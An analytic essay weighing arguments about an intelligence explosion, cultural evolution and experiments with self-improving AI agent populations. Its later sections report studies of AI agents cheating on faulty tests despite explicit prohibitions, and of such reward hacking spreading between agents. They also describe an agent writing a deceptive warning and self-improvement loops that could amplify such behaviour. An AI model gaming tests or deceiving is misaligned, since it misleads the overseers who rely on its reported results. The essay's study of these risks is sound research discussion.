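Suppose a coin has landed heads 73 times in 100. Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of 74/102, or about 73%, on the next flip, so it does as well as the fixed method, which always predicts 73%. If another coin has landed heads only seven times in 100, the rule gives about 8%, while the fixed method still predicts 73%. A person is more general than the rule. Someone who sees the sequence heads, tails, tails repeated many times will predict the next flip almost perfectly, while Laplace's rule will keep giving heads a chance of about one in three.

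None of these methods can beat guessing on a fair coin, but in a world with patterns, some work in many more situations than others. Chollet has since written something similar in the "Future of AI" chapter of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*. He argues that intelligence works because nothing people meet is ever completely new, and he credits humans with "extreme generalization".

The theorem therefore can't set a useful limit on AI. We need evidence to determine how much experience a mind needs in a new situation. Franklin's men needed more than they could get in time, but we can't infer from their case whether a machine would need three days or three decades to adapt to something new.

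### Children who grow up without culture

Chollet also points to feral children, who spend their early years without human company. He grants that evidence is scarce but says these children develop no human intelligence and can't acquire language when they return to society.

Yudkowsky answers that this shows the mind depends on culture, but doesn't show where its design is stored. The visual cortex also fails to develop properly without light, though light doesn't contain the instructions for building it. Genes can supply most of those instructions even if development needs light to start, because nearly every child in the evolutionary past could see. Children also nearly always grew up among other people, so natural selection would not have prepared them for isolation.

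He is right that the inference fails. But reading shows that culture can supply the design of an ability as well as trigger its development. Feral children go without light conversation, games, teaching and affection all together, so their cases can't show which abilities develop like sight and which like reading. The training studies of imitation and the follow-up in Nicaragua are more useful because they examine the effects of particular kinds of experience.

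Even if culture supplies most of the design of human intelligence, a machine may be able to learn that design from records of the culture. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) disputes talk of superintelligence, arguing that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so a machine that outperforms individuals has not surpassed it. That is a fair objection to tests that compare a model with one person. But a language model learns from the writing of millions of people, so it isn't an isolated individual either.

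### What exceptional people can show

Chollet argues that if brains set the limit, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and take over the world. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) that people who changed history usually needed more than intelligence. He gives the example of William James Sidis, an American child prodigy for whom intelligence was not enough.

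Crivello disagrees, citing Newton, who worked out calculus and his theory of gravity in the countryside during a plague, and Einstein, who discovered special relativity while working in a patent office. Other physicists had better jobs and more colleagues. Crivello concludes that civilization advances as fast as its fastest member.

These are poor examples for his purpose. Calculus is a case of multiple invention, and Henrich and Muthukrishna list relative time as another. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay that applies Henrich's work to AI, adds that Einstein recombined existing ideas, including Maxwell's equations and Galileo's principle of relativity. But thousands of physicists knew those ideas and very few put them together, so individual ability surely made some difference.

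Yudkowsky's better reply is that all human brains are very similar. Suppose an ability needed ten separate genetic parts, and half the population had each part. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the parts for how they work together. Complex mental machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. Einstein may have had a slightly better version of the usual brain, but not one 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster. We can therefore learn little about what such a brain could do by comparing people with one another, whatever the result.

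### AlphaGo Zero

Chollet notes that billions of people have lived and none has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own. He infers that a superhuman AI couldn't do so either. Yudkowsky thinks this inference relies on a more general principle, that no single agent can get much further with a problem than a civilization that has worked hard on it.

The board game Go provides a counterexample. Human players learn from a long tradition of recorded games and from stronger opponents, and no person could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then beaten the professionals. DeepMind's program AlphaGo also began with records of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch by playing against itself, and within three days it was far better than any human.

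So a cultural tradition doesn't limit what one system can discover. AlphaGo Zero's result is weaker evidence about science and technology. As *Limits to Learning* points out, self-play gave the program almost unlimited data. Each game was quick, and the rules determined the winner. Someone testing a drug has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill. Yudkowsky observes that human civilization also taught itself, but that this took thousands of years.

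Mathematics lies in between, because proofs are hard to find but can be checked without an experiment. In his newsletter Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, such models depend on inherited culture because they learn from human writing, but they can still go beyond what they inherited.

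Smith also quotes Clifford Sosin, who thinks AI does well at mathematics and coding because answers there are easy to check. In other fields, Sosin argues, a better reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts but can't produce new facts without contact with reality. His claim is more careful than Chollet's because it allows the bottleneck to differ between fields.

### One champion against a crowd

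In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a single game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with the help of four strong players. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that human brains combine inefficiently, because people can exchange thoughts only through speech and writing, which are slow. On this view, beating 1,000 people takes less than 1,000 times one person's brainpower.

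Crivello similarly notes that 1.2 million people jointly controlling a Pokémon video game took 394 hours to finish it, compared with about 25 for a child playing alone.

Both cases are consistent with the laboratory finding that extra people help only under certain conditions, but the conditions in both were unusually bad for a group. The chess players had to agree on one move at a time, so they couldn't try different plans and compare the results, as the separated pairs in Derex and Boyd's experiment could. One game is also too short for anyone to build on an earlier generation's work. Kasparov himself had learned from generations of chess players.

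The game is therefore good evidence that, contrary to the location claim, a skill can reside in one person, but it is weak evidence about how civilizations innovate. If anything, it points to an advantage for AI that Chollet overlooks, since machines that can exchange information faster than people may also combine more efficiently.

### Is progress linear?

Chollet argues that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, and that mathematics is not moving much faster than it did in 1920. He also claims that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, meaning by the same factor in each period.

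Yudkowsky points out that the growth of world output refutes that general claim. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years. Crivello adds that output per person has also risen greatly, so population growth can't explain all of the increase. Obstacles do arise, but people often find ways around them. Otherwise, the world economy would have stopped growing when it ran short of some essential input.

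The narrower claim about science is harder to settle. Yudkowsky broadly accepts it for recent history and blames badly run institutions. Barak thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because science makes its own tools. For example, quantum physics helps people build computers, and computers help them do physics. They may be measuring different things, since problem-solving ability has no natural unit. The same history can look linear if we count major theories but exponential if we count calculations per second.

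Growth in output also doesn't prove that an explosion is coming. Growth of three per cent a year is exponential but not sudden. Self-improvement would have to make growth much faster than it is now to produce an explosion.

Henrich's model of skill produces the linear progress Chollet describes if the number of learners is fixed. If the number doubles every generation, the gain per generation rises by the same amount each time, so total skill grows roughly with the square of time. That is faster than linear but slower than exponential. For faster growth, the learners would also have to get better at learning.

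So the model supports Chollet's description of steady progress but not his conclusion that better artificial brains would leave the pace unchanged. Barak agrees with Chollet about lone geniuses but disputes the same conclusion, without relying on the model. He argues that scientific discovery would speed up if someone could simulate a population of average people that was larger and faster than the real one.

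### How much faster could better brains go?

Chollet writes that brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, but their computers were no faster than before and they couldn't run new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might be about 50 times faster. The researchers would lose some of the benefit while waiting for computers, even if they switched to smaller experiments.

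We can work out what the guess assumes. Let s be the share of research time that people spend thinking, and suppose the rest of the work takes as long as before. The overall speed-up would be:

1 / (1 − s + s/1,000)

To get a speed-up of 50, s has to be about 98%. If researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting, the speed-up stays below two, however fast they think. The formula may be too pessimistic because it leaves out changes in method. Still, the speed-up depends on how much time researchers spend waiting, so neither side can settle the question by reasoning about brains alone.

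Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) predicts that AI will become central to its own development but that friction will keep the process from running away. As developers add more computing power and agents, more of the work will be wasted or duplicated. Even so, AI now appears able to change the pace of progress. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's uncertain estimate that AI help with coding was the main reason for a rough doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress.

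### What Chollet has argued since

Chollet's more recent views give individual minds a larger role. In his textbook he defines intelligence as an efficiency ratio. A more intelligent agent can handle a wider range of new situations with the same experience and inborn knowledge. He designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI to measure this in individual people and programs.

In March 2026, he argued that this ratio has an upper limit. Noahpinion quotes him as comparing greater intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvement hardly matters. He grants that machines will also think faster, remember everything and hold more in mind at once, but says people can mostly get the same benefits from external tools.

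This new version of the bottleneck claim no longer depends on intelligence being in civilization, but it is also doubtful. A notebook improves a person's memory, but the person still has to read it at human speed. In Derex, Edmiston and colleagues' experiment, newcomers who received every successful recipe still took longer to catch up than people who had done the earlier work themselves.

Smith's main reply is that machines could transform the economy even if they were no more intelligent than people, because companies can make more of them. He also thinks they could collect knowledge that no single person has. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, even the people at Zeiss can't fully explain how they do it, because each employee knows different tricks, which makes the company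 a strong example of the location claim. But Smith suggests that a company could record its workers with cameras and sensors and use AI to combine what they know. If that works, a single system could hold knowledge that is now spread across an organisation.

Chollet himself hopes to build AI that improves through experience. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling arc 3 and his path* describes his company Ndea's plan for systems to add useful pieces of code to a library as they solve problems. In his textbook he imagines all AI systems sharing such a library, so that each problem would need solving only once and the systems would be "constantly self-improving". He still dismisses a robot apocalypse as fantasy. These positions are consistent if improvement has strongly diminishing returns, but they differ from his 2017 essay, where he expected superhuman AI to take centuries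 of collective work.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky asks why several of Chollet's arguments don't also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Humans depend on their bodies and surroundings as chimpanzees do, yet humans went to the Moon. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes how people extend the comparison to AI. Human ancestors were once no more capable than chimpanzees, but in a short time by evolutionary standards their descendants had language, science and control of much of the planet. If a modest change in brains could do this, a modest improvement in AI might produce a similar jump.

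Henrich's account suggests a different cause. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has argued that humans pulled ahead because they became able to accumulate culture, which they previously couldn't do at all. An AI that accumulated knowledge slightly faster than people do would not repeat that change, because people already accumulate knowledge. It would be valuable to the human economy but wouldn't create a separate civilization overnight.

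In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope similarly argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution, so it gives no reason to expect a leap in AI.

The argument doesn't require humans and chimpanzees to be equally intelligent as individuals. *Limits to Learning* makes that stronger claim, calling the difference "small to none", but the evidence is against it. By age four, the children in Wobber and Herrmann's study outperformed apes on physical as well as social tasks, though upbringing may explain part of their lead.

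Human culture also started slowly. Henrich dates the factors that set it going to well over a million years ago. He thinks it was hard to start because a large brain is a net advantage only if there is plenty to learn from others, and knowledge can't accumulate without brains able to learn it.

Barnett's argument makes the chimpanzee comparison weak evidence for a sudden jump in AI, but doesn't rule one out. Writing, printing and industrialisation came after culture had begun to accumulate, and they still changed how fast people could build on earlier work. AI systems could cross a threshold of their own if they began to accumulate discoveries among themselves much faster than people can follow.

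Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, offers a different explanation in his essay *Takeoff speeds*. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. These abilities helped humans enormously but had little to do with the tasks a chimpanzee faced. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at them, but there was little selection pressure to produce those changes early. AI developers are trying to make useful systems from the start, so they should find such improvements sooner and progress more smoothly.

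Heyes's genetic starter kit fits this argument well. If humans got so far with such small inherited differences from chimpanzees, some of the changes may have been simple. But Christiano's argument also depends on developers looking in the right places. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make* includes a comment that such changes probably existed, and that the question is whether humans would fail to find the equivalent ones for AI. Developers might miss them if they concentrated on test scores and neglected something that matters only when systems work together for a long time.

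In a written exchange with Christiano about the essay, Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees achieve little because their minds aren't general enough. Evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either, but selecting them for tasks such as making hand axes and outwitting one another produced a brain general enough to do it. He accepted that progress may look different when developers aim for generality, but saw no good reason to be confident that it will be smooth.

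Elsewhere he cites the growth of human ancestors' brains over the last few million years as evidence that extra brain tissue became more valuable as minds improved. But Henrich's culture-gene coevolution would produce the same pattern. We can't determine from the fossils which explanation is right, or how much each contributed.

### Gadgets and the cost of starting again

Both sides of this debate have largely missed a form of recursive self-improvement in Heyes's theory. In the culture-culture coevolution that she and Birch describe, culture improves people's tools and also the minds that do the improving. On their tentative timeline, parts of this process have been under way for hundreds of thousands of years, with no explosion for most of that time.

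This supports Chollet's argument by suggesting that a system can improve its own ability to learn without causing an intelligence explosion, even when the improvements change the basic mechanisms of thought. The support is limited because there is little direct evidence that cultural selection improved imitation or mindreading. Literacy is a better-supported example, and it took thousands of years to reach most of the world's population.

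The reason it took so long may not apply to software. Nobody can copy a cognitive gadget from one brain to another. Every child has to build it again through years of conversation, play or lessons, and it is lost when that person dies. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about knowledge in general, that each new human starts from scratch instead of copying and pasting what others know. By contrast, a company can make a complete copy of a trained AI model in far less time than it takes to teach a child the alphabet.

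Suppose each round of improvement makes learners 1% better at learning, so their ability doubles after about 70 rounds. That would take roughly 1,740 years if each round lasted a human generation of 25 years, but less than six years if each round lasted a month. The slow history of cognitive gadgets is therefore poor evidence that a loop with shorter rounds would also improve slowly.

Copying doesn't remove every delay, because someone still has to find each new improvement, and developers who want a substantially different model usually have to train it again. Identical copies may also make the same mistakes. In Henrich's model, extra learners help because their results vary, so a million copies that behaved alike would add almost nothing. Chollet's shared library could have the same problem if every system adopted the first good solution and stopped looking for a better one.

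## AI agents that inherit one another's discoveries

Several teams have built populations of AI agents that differ from one another and can adopt one another's discoveries. An agent here is a language model together with the code that gives it instructions, tools and a routine for using them. In most of these experiments, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) never change, whereas learning to read changes a child's brain. The agents can therefore pass on discoveries only through their code or through text that other agents can read.

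### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one agent that can run commands and edit files, then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be picked, but any agent can be.
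2. The parent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The first agent solved 20% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents modify existing software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were practical, such as viewing selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

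Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. In one version, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never designed their successors. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In another version, there was no archive and each agent built on the latest one, so a single bad change held back every later agent. The best agent's ancestry shows why the archive helped. Twice, a child scored lower than its parent, but its descendants later outscored every earlier agent. In Derex and Boyd's remedy game, the fully connected groups got stuck because nobody would accept such a temporary loss.

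The improved code also worked with models that the system had not used. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5%, but raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini only from 23% to 33%. Claude gained much more from the same inherited code, although the two models had done about equally well with the original. This may be partly because another Claude model had written the improvements. Still, the comparison counts against any simple version of the location claim, because the code's value depended on the model using it.

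### Group-Evolving Agents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent inherits only from its own ancestors, so if one branch discovers a good tool, the other branches have to discover it again. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) allowed agents to learn from other branches too.

Their system also keeps an archive, but in each round it picks a group of parents, which in these experiments was always a pair. It ranks agents by a score:

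performance × √novelty

Performance is the share of tasks an agent solves. Novelty measures how much the tasks it solves differ from those solved by the four agents most similar to it. If one agent solves 60% of the tasks and has a novelty of 0.04, and another solves 50% and has a novelty of 0.09, their scores are 0.12 and 0.15. The second agent ranks higher because its greater novelty outweighs its lower performance.

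Each parent then puts four things into a shared pool:

- the changes that earlier rounds made to its code
- its attempt at a task it failed to solve
- a log of that attempt, including the tools it used
- the test results, which show what went wrong.

For each parent, a model reads the whole pool and writes advice on how to change that agent's tools, instructions or routine, and the agent turns the advice into new code. The pair produces two children, which differ because each starts from its own parent's code. Children that work join the archive.

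To measure the effect of sharing, Weng and colleagues ran their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same models. They gave it twice as many rounds, so that both systems produced the same number of agents.

| Benchmark | First agent | Separate lineages | Shared pool | Leading human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 56.7% | 71.0% | 71.8% |
| Polyglot | 38.2% | 68.3% | 88.3% | 52.0% |

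The gap between separate lineages and a shared pool is the most informative result. The rise from the first agent to the last is harder to interpret, because the team switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through each run. The models' weights did not change, and new code explains at least part of the rise, since the final agent also beat the first when both used the same model. The comparison with human-designed agents involves different models as well as different code, because those agents used GPT-5.

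Sharing helped agents combine discoveries made on different branches. Weng and colleagues identified nine important tools that appeared during the SWE-bench runs. The best agent with a shared pool had eight of them, and the best agent from the separate lineages had five. The other four had also appeared in the separate lineages, but on branches from which they could not spread. The best sharing agent drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with nine for the best agent without sharing.

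Sharing also helped with repairs. When the team deliberately put a bug into an agent's code, the agent took an average of 1.4 rounds to fix it with a healthy partner and five rounds on its own, though there were only five trials of each.

These results are good evidence for the idea of a collective brain, because the models were the same and only the connections between agents differed. But they compare some sharing with none, so they don't show that sharing with everyone would be better still. *TerraLingua*, a study described below, cites an experiment in which groups of language models innovated most when only partly connected, as groups of people did in the remedy game.

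A full run cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot, with or without sharing. Most of the money went to testing the agents, so a better source of ideas would save money mainly if fewer of its ideas needed testing.

This comes close to cumulative culture, because later agents improved on what earlier ones had made, and the result was far better than the first agent. But people chose the tests and the rule for picking parents, so the agents did not decide what counted as an improvement.

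### An inherited way of improving

These coding agents mostly inherit better tools, such as a command that shows selected lines of a file. A routine for making several attempts and choosing among them is closer to what Heyes calls a mill, because agents can use it on almost any problem.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decides what an agent should try to improve, and no agent could alter it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced agents that can rewrite that procedure too. Over many rounds, these hyperagents added a lasting memory of earlier attempts and a way to track which changes had worked.

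The team then took hyperagents that had developed on two tasks, reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, and gave them a new one, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents were still good at producing better agents. Nearly all the benefit came from the inherited procedure for making improvements rather than from inherited skill at the old tasks.

This procedure is the best candidate for a cognitive gadget in any of these systems. It is general enough to be useful in a new field, later agents inherit it, and selection among many variants shaped it. Hyperagents can also consult the whole archive of earlier agents, so they can learn from more than their own parents.

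Whether the procedure is a mental mechanism depends on what counts as the agent's mind. If the mind is the whole program, the procedure is part of it, but if the mind is only the language model, the procedure is more like a checklist on the wall, because acquiring it doesn't change the model's weights. The second view fits Heyes's own examples better. Monsieur C. lost his ability to read through brain damage, whereas a hyperagent would lose its procedure if someone deleted a file. The procedure can fairly be called a gadget in a loose sense, but not in the sense that reading is one.

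Zhang and colleagues kept the underlying models and the tests fixed and, in the main experiments, also fixed the rule for picking parent agents. They say the results do not yet establish improvement that speeds itself up or continues without limit.

### Notes left on a grid

Coding agents work towards a score. *TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world where agents have no assigned task but must stay alive.

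Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Every step uses energy, which they regain by eating food. An agent dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. It can talk to others nearby, give them energy or steal theirs, and use energy to produce a child with slightly altered personality traits. Its only memory from one step to the next is a short note to itself.

An agent leaves something for later generations by writing a text, which the researchers call an artifact, and placing it on the grid. Other agents can read, edit, carry away or destroy it. In one run, early proposals to cooperate grew into rules for sharing energy, and then into a master plan that used other agents' notes about food. In another, orders to report to a "command hub" were followed by manifestos for independence. One agent wrote a false warning that food was scarce in the south so that it could have the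 area to itself.

After each run, Claude models read the records, rated how new each text was compared with earlier ones, and worked out which earlier texts had influenced it. The researchers used these links to measure the length of each chain of influence. They also calculated the texts' complexity from features such as vocabulary and sentence structure.

They ran the world five times under each of eight sets of conditions, for up to 3,000 steps. Six of them show the pattern:

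| Condition | Average survival of the population, in steps | Texts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, light guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No guidance beyond the rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Longer memory | 755 | 2.8 |
| Longer memory and plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents can't read texts | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Chains of influence grew longest in the standard condition, where the longest chain in a run averaged 175 texts. With plentiful food and longer memory, it averaged 102. The researchers suggest that the longer memory hurt because it gave agents too much to process. Chains stayed short when agents could not read one another's texts. Agents told to be creative wrote a great deal but neglected to eat or reproduce. The researchers conclude that culture accumulates when a population survives long enough and its members have a moderate push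 to create and can read earlier texts.

There is reasonable evidence that texts built on earlier texts, though it relies on a model's judgement of what influenced what. The evidence that the texts improved is weak. The most complex texts came from the populations told to be creative, which died out after little more than one lifetime, so complexity can't be a sign of knowledge built up over generations. The populations that survived longest could not read any texts. The researchers think these agents benefited from having less to process. If so, reading harmed the other agents more than it helped them. Unlike Netsilik families, who depended on inherited knowledge to survive the winter, the agents on the grid did not need it to survive.

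These agents pass on the contents of thought (plans, rules, maps and slogans). They can't show where cognitive gadgets come from, because their model had already learned from human writing how to read, write and reason about others. The agents therefore started with much more than Heyes thinks babies are born with.

An invented language is a more interesting inheritance, since Heyes counts language among the abilities people acquire through culture. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents developed new languages and passed some on to newcomers, including weaker models that could not have invented them. This meets one common test of cumulative culture, but the newcomers were language models, which already had the mechanisms for learning a language.

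### When learning changes the learner

Artificial agents can also learn from one another by changing their weights. *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution* (Cox and Adams, 2026) simulates this with agents that are each a single artificial neuron with two inputs. Each agent receives a mixture of two hidden signals and adjusts its weights until it follows one of them. The signal that is harder to find represents a more useful solution. An agent learns alone about half the time and learns from another agent, chosen at random, the rest of the time.

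When every teacher had the same influence, the whole population ended up with the easy solution. The result reversed when teachers closer to the useful solution had more influence. When this effect was strong enough, a single agent that started with the useful solution converted the other 99.

This resembles Henrich's assumption that people copy the most skilled, and here the learning does change the learner. But the population improves only once, from one solution to another, and the simulation contains the information about which solution is better. Two adjusted weights are also much too simple to count as a specialised mechanism of thought.

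### People who learn from a machine

People can inherit discoveries from AI too. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* that Go players improved after seeing unfamiliar strategies from AlphaGo. They ran an experiment with 1,155 people to find out when such discoveries last.

Participants made ten moves through a network of nodes, where each link gained or lost them points. Most people took the best link available at each move, which could earn up to 2,000 points. A better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 each, which could earn up to 2,650.

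The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first-generation players were machines that had already learned the better strategy. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched the chosen player's moves, repeated them and tried the same network themselves. Later they recorded solutions to new networks for the next generation.

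In the 15 populations without machines, only one of the 600 participants discovered the better strategy, and four others then learned it. People learned it in all 15 populations that began with machines. Nine of these populations kept it in every later generation, and the other six lost it. By the end, everyone in the populations that began with machines had learned through a chain that led back to a machine.

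People at least partly understood what they had inherited. They used the strategy on networks they had not seen before, and about 30% to 50% of each later generation described it in writing, although they knew that nobody would pass on what they wrote. So people, and not only the machine, had learned the strategy. It is still a piece of content rather than a gadget, because "Accept a loss now for a larger gain later" is a rule that an ordinary mind can follow. The experiment also did not test whether people applied the rule to anything else.

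The machines discovered it through practice and did not need to be cleverer than people. They used a very small neural network whose only input was the next available links, and which did no explicit planning. But they trained on 1,000 task networks in about five minutes, while people in the first generation had time for six. This is a small example of progress speeding up because a learner gets experience faster, a possibility Chollet leaves out of his argument about brains.

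The researchers had to choose the task carefully to get this result. In pilot studies, people found simple strategies without help but could not learn ones that required long, exact sequences of moves. In a computer simulation, machine discoveries were lost when they were hard to pass on or when learners could not tell who was doing well. The experiment shows that people can inherit a strategy from AI and keep it, but it does not show how often this will happen.

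### Bad habits spread too

In Brinkmann's experiment, almost 87% of participants chose to learn from the highest scorer they could see. That works well when the score measures what people want. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what AI agents do when the score doesn't measure what people want.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using the same OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was faulty, so correct code could not pass them all. The instructions prohibited cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the faulty test, or report the fault. In many experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, which labelled code that passed the tests as accepted.

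When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to copy. Vaid traced this difference to a sentence in the team instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Results were similar in experiments where Vaid controlled what the record contained. For another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

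Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record cheated too. Agents may have treated acceptance as permission, which would explain why the label had an effect. A cheat also showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not, which may be why they copied even rejected ones.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. In smaller teams, though, warnings were much less effective when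 the record labelled a cheat as accepted. With that label, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the record carried no label.

The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold everywhere, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

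The agents spread a practice and an apparent norm, which are content rather than a gadget. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The models' weights had not changed, so the habit mostly ended with the conversation.

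A way of cheating on tests could last much longer in systems that inherit code. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Group-Evolving Agents both favour agents with high test scores, so an agent that cheated could enter the archive and pass the trick to every descendant. Zhang and colleagues warn that the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop could amplify unwanted behaviour over generations if the tests miss something that matters. They found no harmful behaviour in their agents, which ran in isolation under human supervision.

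## AI research by AI: three kinds of recursive improvement

In most of the experiments with populations of agents, the underlying language model stayed the same. But AI companies use AI to help build their next model, and if that model does more of the work on its successor, the process becomes recursive self-improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three ways this could happen, all based on how humans became more capable.

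### Code, knowledge and specialisation

- Genetic improvement changes the design of an AI system, including its code and the chips it runs on. The design determines how capable the system could become with ideal data and enough computing power.
- Memetic improvement adds reusable products of thought, such as proofs, software tools, simulators and notes. Anything that saves a later system some effort counts. Developers can also train the next model on the best work of the last one.
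- Cooperative improvement comes from specialisation. Agents that divide the work use fewer resources, and can spend what they save on more agents and narrower specialisms.

Genewein and colleagues use Einstein to illustrate the difference between the last two kinds. Even with every relevant physics text, he could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food.

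Human genes change slowly, so culture and specialisation account for most of what people have gained in recent history. The team thinks genetic improvement could matter much more for AI, because AI systems can change their own design quickly and precisely. Natural selection works on random changes and takes generations to spread the useful ones, whereas a programmer or an AI agent can rewrite one part of a system on purpose, test it the same day and undo it if it fails.

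Designs are already improving fast. The team estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these cut the cost of the same AI work by a factor of about 4.5 each year. Most of the gain in algorithms came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, which is also how Henrich thinks technology usually improves.

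Heyes's theory suggests that the line between genetic and memetic improvement is less sharp than it looks. Reading is a mechanism in the brain, yet people inherit it through culture. Similarly, AlphaZero, a later version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi, kept the same design during self-play while its weights changed and its skill improved. Data can supply the mechanisms that process information, which Heyes calls mills, as well as the information they process, which she calls grist.

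### Would the next explosion be social?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the social kind of improvement to matter most. They reject the idea of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence, and argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit rather than from better individual brains. Language allowed knowledge to build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy allowed institutions to coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, so Evans and colleagues regard the accounting system as more intelligent than he was.

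This applies the location claim to history but leaves out part of that history. Henrich and Muthukrishna, who also give society a large role, think human brains grew along with culture. If so, we can't conclude from the historical record that better brains contributed nothing.

Evans and colleagues also have evidence from AI. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that these chains often read like a debate between different points of view, with each questioned and checked against the others. When the researchers encouraged such debates, they found that these helped to explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. Models that developers reward only for correct answers also start to produce more of these debates. The finding supports the idea that good reasoning resembles a conversation.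 But it counts against the location claim, because the whole conversation takes place inside one model, which learned from human writing how people argue and can now produce both sides without a partner.

In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and Evans argued that large AI models are cultural and social technologies. On this view, a language model has more in common with writing, printing or a market than with an intelligent agent, because it helps people use what others have learned. The description fits the origin claim, since language models get most of their abilities from human writing. It is less convincing when a model produces something that nobody had written. Genewein and colleagues list a recent example, a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers.

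Even if the next explosion is social, it might not be slow. Human participation is one reason to expect a slower change, since Evans and colleagues foresee mixed groups of humans and AI agents, governed by institutions that somebody has to design. But they also foresee trillions of agents that can copy themselves, divide a problem and combine the results. Such agents could exchange information much faster than people do. An AI chief executive, for example, might in effect talk to every employee instead of relying on layers of managers as a human one does.

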